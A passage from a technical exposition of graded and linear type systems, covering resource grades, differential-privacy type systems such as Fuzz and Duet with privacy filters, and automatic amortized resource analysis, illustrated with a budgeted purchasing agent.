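| Money, in dollars | Add | Take the larger | 60 and 60 give 120 |
| Peak memory in megabytes, if each step releases what it took | Take the larger | Take the larger | 60 and 60 give 60 |
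| Permissions, as a set | Take the union | Take the union | {files} and {files} give {files} |
| Secrecy of a result, as a level | Take the join | Take the join | High and high give high |

Only money requires a type system to treat a sequence differently from a choice. Buying a chair and then a desk costs the sum of the two prices, while buying one or the other costs at most the higher price, so a type system with a single operation for both cases would get one of them wrong.

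Taking the larger number is right for memory only if memory use returns to its starting level after each step. For steps that keep memory, the grade can be a pair (d, p) of net change and peak, and the earlier formula for consecutive steps combines the pairs. This operation is associative and has the neutral element (0, 0), so the pairs form a monoid, but it isn't commutative. For example, a step that takes 60 megabytes and keeps them has the grade (60, 60), and one that releases 60 has the grade (−60, 0). Taking and then releasing gives (0, 60), while the reverse order gives (0, 0) because the second step reuses the space that the first one freed. A semiring of variable grades could not distinguish the two orders, because its addition has to be commutative.

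For permissions, the grade is the set of things a program may access. A program that reads the supplier bids and then sends an email has the grade {bids, email}. The grade is the same for a program that sends the email before reading the bids, which is much safer, and for one that sends a thousand emails. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) notes that combining effects with a join, such as union, is sound but not always precise, and gives this as an advantage of using a monoid instead. A system could record the order by using lists of permissions as grades and concatenating them.

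Variables can also be graded by secrecy. *Same Coeffect, Different Base* uses two levels, low (public) and high (secret). Multiplication takes the higher level and addition takes the lower, so low acts as 1 and high acts as 0. A variable's grade describes the most public place where the program uses it. If a program puts the same salary in a confidential memo and a public report, the salary's grade has to be low. High acts as 0 because the types prevent a program with public output from using a secret, even one it accepts as an argument.

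The grade 1 does not always mean "once". Choudhury and colleagues describe a semiring with only two grades, in which 1 + 1 = 1. It separates variables a program uses from those it ignores, but it would let a program spend a budget of grade 1 any number of times.

A grade can also track several things at once. Pairs of grades combine component by component, so a $60 order that contacts a supplier, followed by a $20 order that sends an email, has the grade ($80, {supplier, email}). In Bianchini and colleagues' version of Java, programmers can define new kinds of grade as ordinary Java classes, and they supply conversions between kinds so that the checker can combine grades of different kinds.

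### Languages that check grades

The cost of ordering n chairs depends on n, so a type that states this cost has to mention n. Types that mention values are called dependent types. They are awkward to combine with linear types because mentioning a variable in a type looks like using it. Quantitative Type Theory, which Conor McBride proposed in 2016 and Robert Atkey refined in 2018, counts a mention in a type as zero uses. Moon, Eades and Orchard (2020), in *Graded Modal Dependent Type Theory*, illustrate this with the function that returns its argument unchanged:

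a :₀ Type, x :₁ a ⊢ x : a

The variable a stands for a type. It is used in type checking but not at run time, so the compiler can erase it.

*Idris 2* (2021) presents the first full programming language built on this theory. The theory allows any semiring, but Idris 2 supports only 0, 1 and ω. A programmer can therefore state that a function needs a list's length only during type checking, or that it uses a channel exactly once. However, the voucher with six uses must have grade ω, the same as a voucher with no limit. For Haskell, GHC implements only 1 and ω.

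In Granule, the type `a [6]` permits exactly six uses of a value of type `a`. A function that copies its argument has the type `a [2] -> (a, a)`, and one that discards its argument has the type `a [0] -> ()`. Granule accepts grades from many semirings. It checks them by passing the resulting equations and inequalities to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such constraints can hold. Granule is still a research language, and the built-in checkers of Haskell and Idris 2 cannot enforce an exact count above one.

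These languages attach grades in two ways. Granule starts from linear types and adds a grade only where the programmer asks for one. Haskell and Idris 2 put a grade on every variable and every function arrow. For about a decade, researchers did not know whether the two designs could express the same things. *Same Coeffect, Different Base*, published in June 2026, translates each design into the other and proves that the translations preserve a program's types, grades and behaviour.

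The designs treat pairs differently. Suppose a program has a pair, a voucher and a delivery slot, that it may use three times. If every variable has a grade, the program can split the pair into three uses of the voucher and three of the slot, then use the voucher without the slot. Strict linear logic forbids this because each use of the pair must take both halves. Such programs can't be translated directly into the linear design unless it adds a construct that permits splitting, which Granule already provides through pattern matching. The stricter rule is better when the halves belong together, as in the paper's example of two threads that depend on each other and must run in parallel. Otherwise the choice is mainly practical, and only putting a grade on every variable keeps old code working when designers add grades to an existing language.

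### Proving that the count is right

A type system could count uses incorrectly and still be safe in the ordinary sense, since the standard mathematical model of a running program doesn't track them. Choudhury and colleagues therefore built a model in which every variable in memory has an allowance, each lookup reduces it, and a program gets stuck if it looks up a variable with too little left. They proved that a well-typed program never gets stuck for this reason. They also showed that exactly one pointer refers to a linear value at run time, which is the property Wadler needed for overwriting arrays in place.

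The more demanding proof showed that inspecting a value to choose a branch must count as a use, a condition that ordinary type safety had not required. Otherwise, a program could base a decision on a variable that the type system counts as unused.

In a small example of such a run from Bianchini and colleagues, a program creates an object, builds a pair that refers to the object twice, and then uses the pair twice. The object starts with an allowance of 4. Because the program will use the pair twice, filling each half takes 2 from the allowance. With an allowance of 3, the program would get stuck halfway through building the pair. Their theorem guarantees only that at least one way of running a well-typed program succeeds, because their model lets a program consume a resource in more than one way.

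A bound on spending needs a similar theorem for effects. Torczon, Suárez Acevedo and colleagues proved both results for a single language in *Effects and Coeffects in Call-By-Push-Value (Extended Version)* (2023). The language's types limit the effects a program may trigger and track the demands it makes on its inputs. They checked the proofs with Coq, a program that verifies them step by step.

### Where a count misleads

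These theorems guarantee that the count of uses is correct, but the number of uses may not be the quantity we want to limit. A company payment card with the grade 8 allows eight purchases, whether they cost $5 or $5,000 each. The grade limits spending only if each use stands for a fixed sum. One variable, b :₅₀ Token, can replace the fifty separate $10 tokens that a linear program had to carry. A function that buys a $60 chair then has the type Token →₆ Receipt.

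The checker can confirm the 6 if the function spends its tokens through smaller operations that already have grades. If the function only calls a supplier's website, the 6 is an unchecked assumption, like any entry in a cost model, and so is the 60 in the type T₆₀ Receipt.

A counted use also doesn't always correspond to a separate action. In Marshall and Orchard's 2022 paper, a Granule program starts a process that sends the number 42 over a channel. The program gives the channel the grade 2, then receives from it twice and adds the results. Under call-by-name evaluation, which repeats a computation each time its result is used, two processes start and the answer is 84. Granule's default is call-by-value, which performs the computation once and reuses the result, so only one process starts. It sends one number, and the program waits forever for another. The type checker accepts the program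 under both evaluation orders.

The same ambiguity would matter for purchases. If a program places a $60 order once and reads the receipt twice, the total should be $60, but if it places the order twice, the total should be $120. Grades on variables do not distinguish these cases unless the type system also controls when effects happen. Marshall and Orchard solved this by prohibiting programs from attaching a grade to the result of an operation that opens a linear channel. Programmers who want a reusable channel have to call a different operation designed for that purpose.

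Branches create a different problem, because the program runs only one of them. Choudhury and colleagues begin their paper with the expression "if x then y + 1 else y − 1", in which y appears twice but the program uses it once. The checker gives both branches the same grade, raising the lower grade to match the higher one, because adding the grades would count both uses of y. A program that buys either a $60 chair or a $5 lamp therefore has the cost grade 60.

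Raising the cheaper branch's grade to match the other requires an order on the grades. In a system that counts uses exactly, no grade can replace another, so the checker rejects any program whose branches use a variable a different number of times. Interval grades allow the branches to differ. The choice between the chair and the lamp has the grade 5..60, and eight such choices have the grade 40..480. Checking the upper bound against the budget prevents overspending, although one chair and seven lamps would cost only $95.

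Branching on a secret can reveal information about it. Suppose a program emails "yes" if a salary is above $100,000 and "no" otherwise. Neither branch mentions the salary, but the email reveals whether it is above $100,000. A type system can prevent this by counting the inspection as a use. In the two-level system of *Same Coeffect, Different Base*, a program may branch on a variable only if the variable's grade covers a use of grade 1, which in that system means low. The checker therefore rejects the program if the salary's grade is high.

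The hardest case is use that grows with the input. An agent that buys a $60 chair for each of n new employees spends 60n dollars, so no fixed number is the right grade for every n. Bounded linear logic was designed for this case, and its full version uses formulas as grades. Dal Lago and Hofmann (2009) explain in *Bounded Linear Logic, Revisited* that these formulas are sums of products of binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose a given number of items from a larger group. For example, there are x(x − 1)/2 ways to choose two of x items, so an agent that compares every pair among ten quotes makes 45 comparisons.

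Binomial coefficients suit loops whose passes grow longer. For example, an agent could compare each new quote with all the earlier ones, making 0 comparisons for the first quote, 1 for the next and so on up to x − 1. The total is again x(x − 1)/2. In general, if one of these formulas gives the resource use of each pass, another gives the total. According to Dal Lago and Hofmann, this was the main reason for choosing them, since more familiar ways of writing polynomials lack this property.

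Granule handles simpler cases by letting a grade refer to the length of a list. Marshall and Orchard define a function that sends every item in a list of length n over a channel of grade n. If the list is empty, n is 0 and the function doesn't use the channel. Otherwise it sends one item, which takes one use and leaves n − 1 uses for the remaining n − 1 items. The process that receives the items has no list to measure, so the program has to pass it n separately. A purchasing agent working through a supplier's web page of unknown length would likewise have to learn n first, or choose a limit.

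Dal Lago and Hofmann note that programmers using bounded linear logic would have to supply the polynomials themselves, and that no algorithm could work out the types for every program. They extended the logic so that it could express many more natural programs, but they proposed it as a tool for proving that other, more convenient systems keep their programs within polynomial time, not as a language to program in.

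## Privacy budgets: a limit on queries chosen one at a time

Bounded linear logic limits how much of a resource a program uses, and similar arithmetic can limit how much private information a program reveals. Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask how many of its patients are over 40. A researcher who already knows every patient's age except John Doe's can work out from the exact count whether Doe is over 40. The hospital can keep any single answer from revealing this by adding random noise to each one. But the researcher can ask the same question a thousand times, average the answers until the noise cancels out, and learn whether Doe is over 40.

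Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined in 2006, measures how much each answer leaks, so that the hospital can limit the total. A randomized query q is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases b and b′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[q(b′) ∈ S].

One person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the query's privacy loss. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) gives the example of a patient who fears that a published answer will lead to a refusal of health insurance. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so a 5 percent risk of refusal without the patient's record becomes at most about 5.5 percent with it.

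Privacy losses add up across queries. If the probability of one query's answer can change by a factor of at most e^ε₁, and that of another's by at most e^ε₂, the probability of any pair of answers can change by at most their product, e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This rule, called basic composition, holds even if the second query depends on the first answer. *Bunched Fuzz* (wunder, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2023) specifies that the second query's loss must then be at most ε₂ whatever the first answer was. The hospital can therefore set a privacy budget and subtract each query's loss from it. Reed and Pierce say that the hospital must destroy the database once the budget runs out. They modelled their type system on linear logic because queries consume data in this way.

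### How Fuzz calculates the cost of a program

The amount of noise a query needs depends on its sensitivity. A function has sensitivity c if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most c × d. The distance between two databases is the number of records that appear in only one of them. Counting the patients over 40 has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing a patient changes the count by at most 1. The hospital can make a query of sensitivity c satisfy ε-differential privacy by adding noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with scale c/ε. A researcher can't make the noise relatively smaller by scaling up the answer. A query that returns 1,000 if Doe is over 40 and 0 otherwise has sensitivity 1,000, so it gets 1,000 times as much noise as the count.

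Reed and Pierce's language, Fuzz, uses graded types to work out sensitivities. The notation x :ᵣ A means that the result changes by at most r times as much as x does. *Solo* (Abuah, Darais and Near, 2021) shows the calculation for x + x, where each x has grade 1 and the rule for addition adds the grades to give 2. Grades can be fractions, such as 1/2 for x/2. The function x² has no finite sensitivity, so its grade is ∞.

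Fuzz also has a scaling operator, written !ᵣ. The type !ᵣA has the same values as A, but the distances between them are r times as large. A function of type A ⊸ B has sensitivity 1, so one of type !₂A ⊸ B may double the distances between values of A. The typing rule for building a value of type !ᵣA multiplies by r the grades of all the variables used to build it, much as the storage rule did in bounded linear logic.

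For random results, Fuzz has the type ○A, a computation that draws an A at random. Reed and Pierce fix a value of ε and measure the distance between two such computations by how far the logarithm of any outcome's probability differs between them, in units of ε. On this scale, a function has sensitivity 1 exactly when it is ε-differentially private. A program of type !ₙDB ⊸ ○A, where DB is the type of databases, therefore has a privacy loss of at most nε. Two rules govern random computations:

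return: from Γ ⊢ e : A, infer ∞ · Γ ⊢ return e : ○A

sequence: from Δ ⊢ e : ○A and Γ, x :∞ A ⊢ u : ○B, infer Δ + Γ ⊢ let x = e in u : ○B

The grade ∞ on x lets a program use a noisy answer any number of times, because further calculation on a published answer reveals nothing more about the patients. The ∞ in the return rule prevents a program from publishing the database without noise within any finite privacy budget.

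Suppose q₁ counts the patients over 40, and q₂ uses the noisy count to decide what to ask next. Each adds enough noise for a loss of ε. The following program publishes both answers:

let x = q₁ d in let y = q₂ x d in return (x, y)

The checker derives its cost like this:

1. The first query uses the database once: d :₁ DB ⊢ q₁ d : ○Number.
2. So does the second, which may also use x freely: x :∞ Number, d :₁ DB ⊢ q₂ x d : ○Number.
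3. The last step uses only the noisy answers: x :∞ Number, y :∞ Number ⊢ return (x, y) : ○(Number ⊗ Number).
4. The sequence rule joins lines 2 and 3. The database's grade is 1 + 0: x :∞ Number, d :₁ DB ⊢ let y = q₂ x d in return (x, y) : ○(Number ⊗ Number).
5. The sequence rule then adds line 1. The grade becomes 1 + 1, so the whole program has the type ○(Number ⊗ Number) with d :₂ DB.

The program's privacy loss is 2ε, or 0.2 if ε is 0.1.

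Queries about different people use less of the privacy budget than queries about the same people. If a program splits the database into patients over 40 and everyone else, each person's record is in only one part, so running one ε-private query on each part uses ε in total. Reed and Pierce use this in a program that finds clusters in a set of points. Each round takes three noisy measurements of every cluster and uses 3ε, however many clusters there are. They ran two rounds on 12,500 artificial points with a total privacy loss of 0.05, and the program usually came reasonably close to the true centres.

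In Fuzz, the privacy loss in a type has to be a constant. DFuzz, an extension by Marco Gaboardi and colleagues, lets it depend on the size of the data or the number of repetitions, so n rounds of clustering can have a privacy loss of 3nε. In *Really Natural Linear Indexed Type Checking*, Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015) give the example of a function that applies f to every item in a list. Its sensitivity to f is the length of the list, i, which DFuzz can put in the type, while Fuzz has to use ∞. They also proved that no algorithm can type-check every DFuzz program correctly. Their practical checker solves an approximate version of the problem, so it never accepts an invalid program but rejects some valid ones.

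### Tighter totals, and why Duet needs two languages

Adding up the losses gives a safe but loose bound. After 100 queries at ε = 0.1, basic composition gives a total loss of 10, which would let one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000. That total assumes that every answer reveals as much as possible and that all the answers point in the same direction. Usually the noise makes some answers point towards Doe's presence in the database and others away from it, so the losses partly cancel.

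Advanced composition takes advantage of this, but it needs a weaker definition of privacy. A query is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[q(b′) ∈ S] + δ.

Roughly speaking, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For k queries that each have a loss of ε, and any δ′ above zero, the total is at most

ε′ = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)),

with a failure probability of δ′. For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are 1.05 and 5.26, so the total is about 6.3. Advanced composition isn't always better. For ten such queries it gives 1.8, while addition gives 1, and it overtakes addition only at the 35th query.

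Fuzz can't use this definition because its rules multiply. Suppose a query protects any single hospital visit with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and each patient has up to ten visits on record. To protect a whole patient, the query has to hide a change of ten records. Under the original definition, the loss for k records is kε, which is what Fuzz's multiplication gives. For (ε, δ), however, Toro, Darais and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Linear Types for Differential Privacy*, give the bound

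(kε, kδe^((k − 1)ε)).

With ten visits, multiplication would give a δ of 10⁻⁵, or one chance in 100,000, while the correct formula gives about 0.08, or one chance in twelve. A type system that multiplied δ would therefore approve programs based on a guarantee that did not hold.

Duet (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by using two languages. Its sensitivity language allows scaling, as Fuzz does, and tracks how much one person's record can change a result. A program then passes the result through a noise mechanism into the privacy language, which can add privacy losses but cannot scale them. Repeating an (ε, δ) query k times on the same database still gives a total privacy loss of at most (kε, kδ), because this adds k separate losses. Duet also supports newer definitions of privacy, such as Rényi differential privacy, whose bounds on privacy loss stay tight when a program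 adds them.

The ban on scaling prevents Duet programmers from writing a general function that repeats any private computation n times, so Duet needs a built-in rule for each kind of loop. Jazz, a language by Toro and colleagues, allows such functions again by writing the privacy loss of each repetition explicitly in the type. *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning via Metrics* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2018) extends Fuzz itself to (ε, δ), but Near and colleagues point out that the result cannot track separate privacy losses for several inputs.

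### Choosing queries as the answers come in

So far, the checker has analyzed complete programs, but researchers rarely choose all their queries in advance. They look at an answer, decide what to ask next, and stop when they have learned enough. Advanced composition lets them choose each query based on earlier answers, but they have to fix the number of queries and the privacy loss of each one beforehand. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) asked what happens if the number of queries and their privacy losses can also depend on earlier answers.

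Basic composition still works. Each query's loss stays within its own ε whatever the answers are, so the sum of these εs so far always bounds the total loss. The advanced formula fails because an analyst can choose when to stop. If an analyst is trying to tell which of two databases the hospital holds, each noisy answer moves the evidence towards one or the other. At any point fixed in advance, the total evidence is unlikely to be far above its average. But an analyst who can stop at any time can keep asking until the evidence is unusually strong.

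Rogers and colleagues therefore defined two tools:

- A privacy filter takes a fixed budget (ε, δ) and the costs of the queries so far, and decides whether the next query may run. With probability at least 1 − δ, it stops the analyst before the actual privacy loss exceeds ε.
- A privacy odometer has no fixed budget. It reports a running bound on the loss, which is correct at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

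Their filter matches advanced composition apart from constant factors. For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, it needs a budget of about 8.7, compared with 6.3 under advanced composition and 10 when the ε values are added. They also proved that an odometer sometimes has to give a looser bound than a filter, because it must stay correct wherever the analyst stops. But the gap is small, and it disappears for the very low values of δ that people normally use. According to *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool that tracks privacy loss while a program runs, Feldman and Zrnic later developed filters and odometers for Rényi differential privacy.

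### Adaptive Fuzz: check each query, then charge for it

Winograd-Cort, Haeberlen and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Adaptive Differential Privacy*, combined a filter with Fuzz's type checker. In their language, Adaptive Fuzz, the analyst's main program has no access to the database. It can only submit queries, which the system handles in five steps:

1. The analyst's program builds a query and states its privacy loss.
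2. The system fills in every value it already knows, so that a cost written as a formula becomes a number.
3. Fuzz's type checker confirms that the query's loss is no more than stated.
4. The filter checks that the budget can cover this loss on top of all the earlier ones.
5. The query runs and publishes a noisy answer, which the analyst's program can use to build the next query.

If the type checker or the filter rejects a query, the query does not run on the data, and the analyst can submit one that uses less of the privacy budget. The rejection reveals nothing new about the data, because the filter uses only the stated privacy losses. Step 2 also achieves much of what DFuzz achieves with more complicated types, since any size available to the analyst's program is already a plain number when the query is type-checked.

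Winograd-Cort and colleagues tested the language on census records for a million people, using 145 facts about each person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The program improves its prediction in rounds of 145 queries each. They set the budget at ε = 0.5 and δ = 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion), and gave each query a loss of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

| Method | Queries within the budget | Full rounds | Can the analyst decide when to stop? |
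|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 1,024 | 7 | Yes |
| Privacy filter | More than 10,000 | 72 | Yes |
| Advanced composition | About 24,000 | More than 150 | No |

Advanced composition allows the most queries, but the analyst has to fix the number of queries at the start and loses the unused part of the budget if the prediction stops improving early. With a filter, the analyst could stop after 15 or 20 rounds and keep the rest for other work. Lowering the privacy loss per query allows more rounds but adds more noise. At a loss of 2⁻¹³ per query, the filter allowed 1,163 rounds, but the noise overwhelmed the improvements long before then.

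The analyst also has to decide how much to put in each query. If a whole round is one query, the type checker computes its total privacy loss in advance, and the filter accepts or refuses all of it. If the round is 145 separate queries, the filter can usually count a smaller total loss, but the budget may run out partway through, wasting what the round has already used.

Their main theorem covers every possible analyst. It assumes that the type checker accepts a query only if its stated loss is correct, and that the filter is valid for a total budget (εₜ, δₜ). Then, for any analyst, any two databases b and b′ that differ in one record, any number k, and any set S of possible sequences of up to k answers,

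Pr[the answers from b are in S] ≤ e^εₜ × Pr[the answers from b′ are in S] + δₜ.

The theorem limits the total effect any one person's record can have on what the analyst sees, no matter how many questions the analyst asks. It holds even if nobody knows the analyst's program in advance or trusts its author, so the analyst could be an AI agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last.

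The limit covers only the answers, so an analyst may learn more in other ways. A query could be written to run for a long time only if Doe is in the database, so the delay would reveal his presence. Winograd-Cort and colleagues excluded such timing attacks from their proof. Their prototype also used ordinary pseudo-random numbers, which may weaken the protection the noise provides.

The budget must also cover the whole database, not each analyst separately. If the hospital gave two researchers budgets of 0.5 each and they compared their answers, the total privacy loss could reach 1. Similarly, two purchasing helpers who were each allowed to spend the same $500 could spend $1,000 between them.

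## Automatic amortized resource analysis: paying for later operations in advance

Every budget so far has included the most each step could use. This gives loose bounds when the worst cases can't occur together, as with the two orders that shared a delivery fee. If a step that uses a lot can happen only after many that use little, the bound for a long run can be hundreds of times the actual use.

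Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost introduced automatic amortized resource analysis in 2003. The analysis reserves credit at steps that use few resources and applies it to later steps that use more. Unlike a fixed grade, it can also describe spending that grows with the input, such as a $60 chair for each of n new employees.

### Tarjan's potential method

Amortizing a debt means putting money aside at intervals to pay it off. Tarjan (1985) applied this idea to running time in *Amortized Computational Complexity*. His first example is a stack, where a program adds and removes items only at the top. Each operation removes zero or more items and then adds one. Adding or removing an item takes one unit of time.

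A hundred operations take at most 200 steps in total, because they add at most 100 items and can't remove more items than they added. Adding up the maximum for each operation gives a looser bound of 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050, because the hundredth operation can take 100 steps if the first 99 only added items and the last removes them all.

Tarjan gave two ways to reach the lower figure. In the banker's view, the computer runs on coins and each operation receives two. One coin pays for adding the new item, and the other stays with that item to pay for its removal. The physicist's view, which Tarjan credited to Sleator, gives each state of the data a number Φ, its potential. If an operation really costs t and changes the potential from Φ to Φ′, its amortized cost is

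a = t + Φ′ − Φ.

An operation that raises the potential pays more than its real cost, and one that lowers it pays less. Over n operations, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

t₁ + … + tₙ = (a₁ + … + aₙ) + Φ₀ − Φₙ.

This is a telescoping sum. If the potential starts at zero and never becomes negative, the real total is at most the amortized total. The bound involves no probabilities, so it holds for every sequence of operations.

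### A queue made from two lists

Suppose the purchasing agent always handles the oldest order first. It needs a queue, but many languages provide lists that are quick to change only at the front. A standard solution uses two lists. The agent pushes each new order onto the front of an in-list and pops the next order to handle from the front of an out-list. When the out-list is empty, the agent moves every order over from the in-list, one at a time, which reverses their sequence and puts the oldest at the front.

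Let each push, move and pop cost 1, and let the potential be the length of the in-list. Here is a run with three orders, a, b and c:

| Operation | In-list afterwards | Out-list afterwards | Real cost | Potential afterwards | Amortized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a | a | empty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Add b | b, a | empty | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Add c | c, b, a | empty | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Take a | empty | b, c | 4 | 0 | 1 |
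| Take b | empty | c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take c | empty | empty | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding an order has an amortized cost of 2, one for the push and one for the rise in potential. Taking an order always has an amortized cost of 1. If the agent first has to move m orders, the real cost is m + 1, but the potential falls by m. Adding n orders and taking n orders therefore cost at most 2n + n = 3n.

Worst cases give a far higher total. With n orders in the in-list, taking one can cost n + 1. Charging that for all n removals, and 1 for each addition, gives n² + 2n. For 100 orders, this bound is 10,200, while the amortized bound is 300. (Hoffmann (2011), in *Types with Potential*, analyses the same queue but counts each move as two list operations, so his amortized costs are 3 and 1.)

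The type systems use a stricter form of the method. They require each step's cost to be no more than the fall in potential:

tᵢ ≤ Φᵢ₋₁ − Φᵢ.

Adding these inequalities gives

t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ Φ₀ − Φₙ ≤ Φ₀,

provided that the last potential isn't negative. No step then has an amortized cost above zero, and, as *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (2026) points out, the initial potential covers the whole program. The $500 that the purchasing agent passed from step to step was already a potential of this kind. What Tarjan's method adds is that part of the balance can depend on the state of the data, as it does on the length of the in-list.

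### From free memory cells to numbers

Tarjan left the choice of potential to the person doing the analysis, who had to find a formula that made the proof work. Hofmann and Jost found a way for a compiler to choose it, although they did not start from Tarjan's work. According to Hoffmann and Jost, a colleague pointed out the similarity only around 2004. (Jan Hoffmann, who wrote that survey with Jost, was Martin Hofmann's doctoral student. Their surnames differ by one letter.)

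In 2000 Hofmann was translating programs into C code that never requests extra memory while it runs. He introduced a linear type, written ◇, whose values each stand for one free memory cell. A program must use up a ◇ to create a list element, and it can recover one by taking an element apart. Since a program can't create a ◇ from nothing, all its memory must come with its input. Counting the ◇s among a function's arguments therefore gives the amount of memory it needs.

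Writing these tokens into every program by hand would be tedious, so in 2001 Hofmann asked Jost whether a compiler could insert them. Jost found that it could, but that the position of the tokens created needless distinctions between types. For example, (A ⊗ ◇) → B and (◇ ⊗ A) → B are different types, although both describe a function that needs an A and one free cell. Jost therefore kept only the number of tokens, so ◇ ⊗ A ⊗ ◇ became (A, 2).

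Standard optimization software could find the numbers, but some of the best answers were fractions. For example, a function that adds up each pair of neighbouring numbers in a list creates one new element for every two old ones, so it needs half a memory cell per original element. This displeased Hofmann, because his C programs could not point to half a cell. The two men proved that a fractional solution can always be turned into a whole-number one, a main result of their 2003 paper. That paper covered only memory, and only bounds proportional to the size of the input. Dozens of later works extended the method to other resources and languages, according to *Dependently-Typed AARA* (2026).

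### Putting potential into types

The type Lᵖ(A) describes a list of As that carries p units of potential per element. If the list has n elements, v₁ to vₙ, its potential is

Φ([v₁, …, vₙ] : Lᵖ(A)) = p × n + Φ(v₁ : A) + … + Φ(vₙ : A).

A list of new employees who each need a $60 chair has the type L⁶⁰(Employee). The company doesn't have to know the list's length, n, when it writes the program. Once it has the list, it can compare 60n with the budget before the agent orders anything.

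Types can be nested. If each order has a $5 delivery fee and contains items at $60 each, a list of orders has the type L⁵(L⁶⁰(Item)). Three orders containing two, four and one items carry 5 × 3 + 60 × 7 = 435 units.

A type can also attach different amounts to different alternatives. A value of type Aᵖ + Bʳ is either an A with p units attached or a B with r units attached. If each request on a list is for either a $60 chair or a $5 lamp, the list can have the type L⁰(Chair⁶⁰ + Lamp⁵). Requests for one chair and seven lamps then carry $95, their exact price, whereas the interval grade for eight such requests had to allow for $480.

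None of this potential exists while the program runs, so a list of type L⁶⁰(Employee) is stored exactly like any other list. Hoffmann and Jost stress this because readers have often assumed otherwise.

Function types are written A –q/q′→ B, where q/q′ is the annotation from the purchasing example. The argument and result can now carry potential in addition to those free units.

### The typing rules

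The judgement

Γ; q ⊢ e : A; q′

means that q free units, together with the potential on the variables in Γ, are enough to run e. Afterwards q′ units are free, and the result carries the potential in the type A. No amount may be negative.

Costs enter a program through the expression tick c, which does nothing except use c units:

tick: from nothing, infer q + c ⊢ tick c : Unit; q.

A programmer can write tick 60 next to the code that orders a chair. A negative tick releases resources, so tick −20 records the return of a $20 deposit. The memory step annotated 60/60, which takes 60 megabytes and then frees them, contains tick 60 and later tick −60.

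To run one expression after another, the second has to start with what the first leaves:

sequence: from Γ; q ⊢ e : A; p and Δ, x : A; p ⊢ u : B; q′, infer Γ, Δ; q ⊢ let x = e in u : B; q′.

The first expression e uses q and the potential on Γ to cover its cost. It leaves p free units and a result x that may carry potential. The potential on Δ remains unchanged until u uses it. A fall in the total potential therefore covers the cost of each expression, and the intermediate amounts cancel when the two falls are added. This is the same telescoping sum as before, applied to program steps instead of operations on a stack.

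Two more rules move potential between lists and the free units. Writing x :: y for the list with first element x and remaining elements y, they are

add: x : A, y : Lᵖ(A); q + p ⊢ x :: y : Lᵖ(A); q

take apart: from Γ; q ⊢ e₁ : B; q′ and Γ, x : A, y : Lᵖ(A); q + p ⊢ e₂ : B; q′, infer Γ, l : Lᵖ(A); q ⊢ case l of ([] → e₁, x :: y → e₂) : B; q′.

Adding an element to a list sets p units aside, and taking the list apart releases p units for its first element. An agent can't increase its allowance by adding a tenth name to the list of employees, because the add rule requires another $60 for that name. The rule for taking lists apart has two cases because an empty list releases nothing.

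Programs may also discard potential they don't need, so the system is affine. Hoffmann and Jost note that forbidding this makes the analysis give exact resource usage instead of upper bounds.

### Dividing potential when a program uses data twice

A list, unlike a budget, is harmless to copy. The danger is that both copies might carry the same potential. Programs can therefore use a variable as often as they like, provided that they divide its potential between the uses:

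share: from Γ, x₁ : A₁, x₂ : A₂; q ⊢ e : B; q′, infer Γ, x : A; q ⊢ share x as x₁, x₂ in e : B; q′, provided that A divides into A₁ and A₂.

The list type Lᵖ(A) divides into Lʳ(A₁) and Lˢ(A₂) if p ≥ r + s and A divides into A₁ and A₂. A list of type L⁶⁰(Employee) can become two lists of type L³⁰(Employee), or one of type L⁶⁰(Employee) and one of type L⁰(Employee), but not two of type L⁶⁰(Employee). A program that only counts the employees can use the L⁰(Employee) copy, which has no potential. Bounded linear logic divides a value's permitted uses in the same way, but amortized resource analysis limits only the value's potential and lets the value be used freely.

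For example, the queue's type gives the in-list 1 unit per order and the out-list none. Suppose two helpers receive the same queue, with 100 orders in the in-list and an empty out-list, and each takes one order from its own copy. Each helper moves 100 orders, so together they make 200 moves, but the in-list's 100 units cover only 100 of them. Tarjan's argument no longer applies, because it assumes that each operation starts from the state the previous one left.

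The sharing rule detects the problem. Both helpers need an in-list with 1 unit per order, so the shared list must carry 2 per order, and adding an order to it takes 3 units instead of 2. Hoffmann and Jost say that hand-made amortized proofs generally fail when a program reuses old versions of its data. Their method works for functional programs, where such reuse is normal, because it attaches potential to each reference rather than to the data itself.

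Functions need a stricter rule because a program may call a function many times, and if the function captured a list with potential, every call could use the same potential. The basic system therefore lets a function capture only data without potential. Data with potential must be passed as an argument, so that each call supplies its own. Another solution is a separate type for functions that a program can call only once.

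### Appending lists

The following function joins two lists by copying the first onto the front of the second. It costs 1 for each element copied.

```
append (x, y) = case x of
  []     → y
  h :: t → let _ = tick 1 in
           let z = append (t, y) in
           h :: z
```

If x has n elements, the cost is n, so x needs at least 1 unit per element. But the program may later need potential on the combined list as well. For any s that isn't negative, append has the type

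L¹⁺ˢ(A) × Lˢ(A) –0/0→ Lˢ(A).

The checker confirms this as follows:

1. If x is empty, the result is y, which already has the type Lˢ(A).
2. Otherwise, taking x apart releases 1 + s units. The rest of the list, t, still has the type L¹⁺ˢ(A).
3. The tick uses 1 unit and leaves s.
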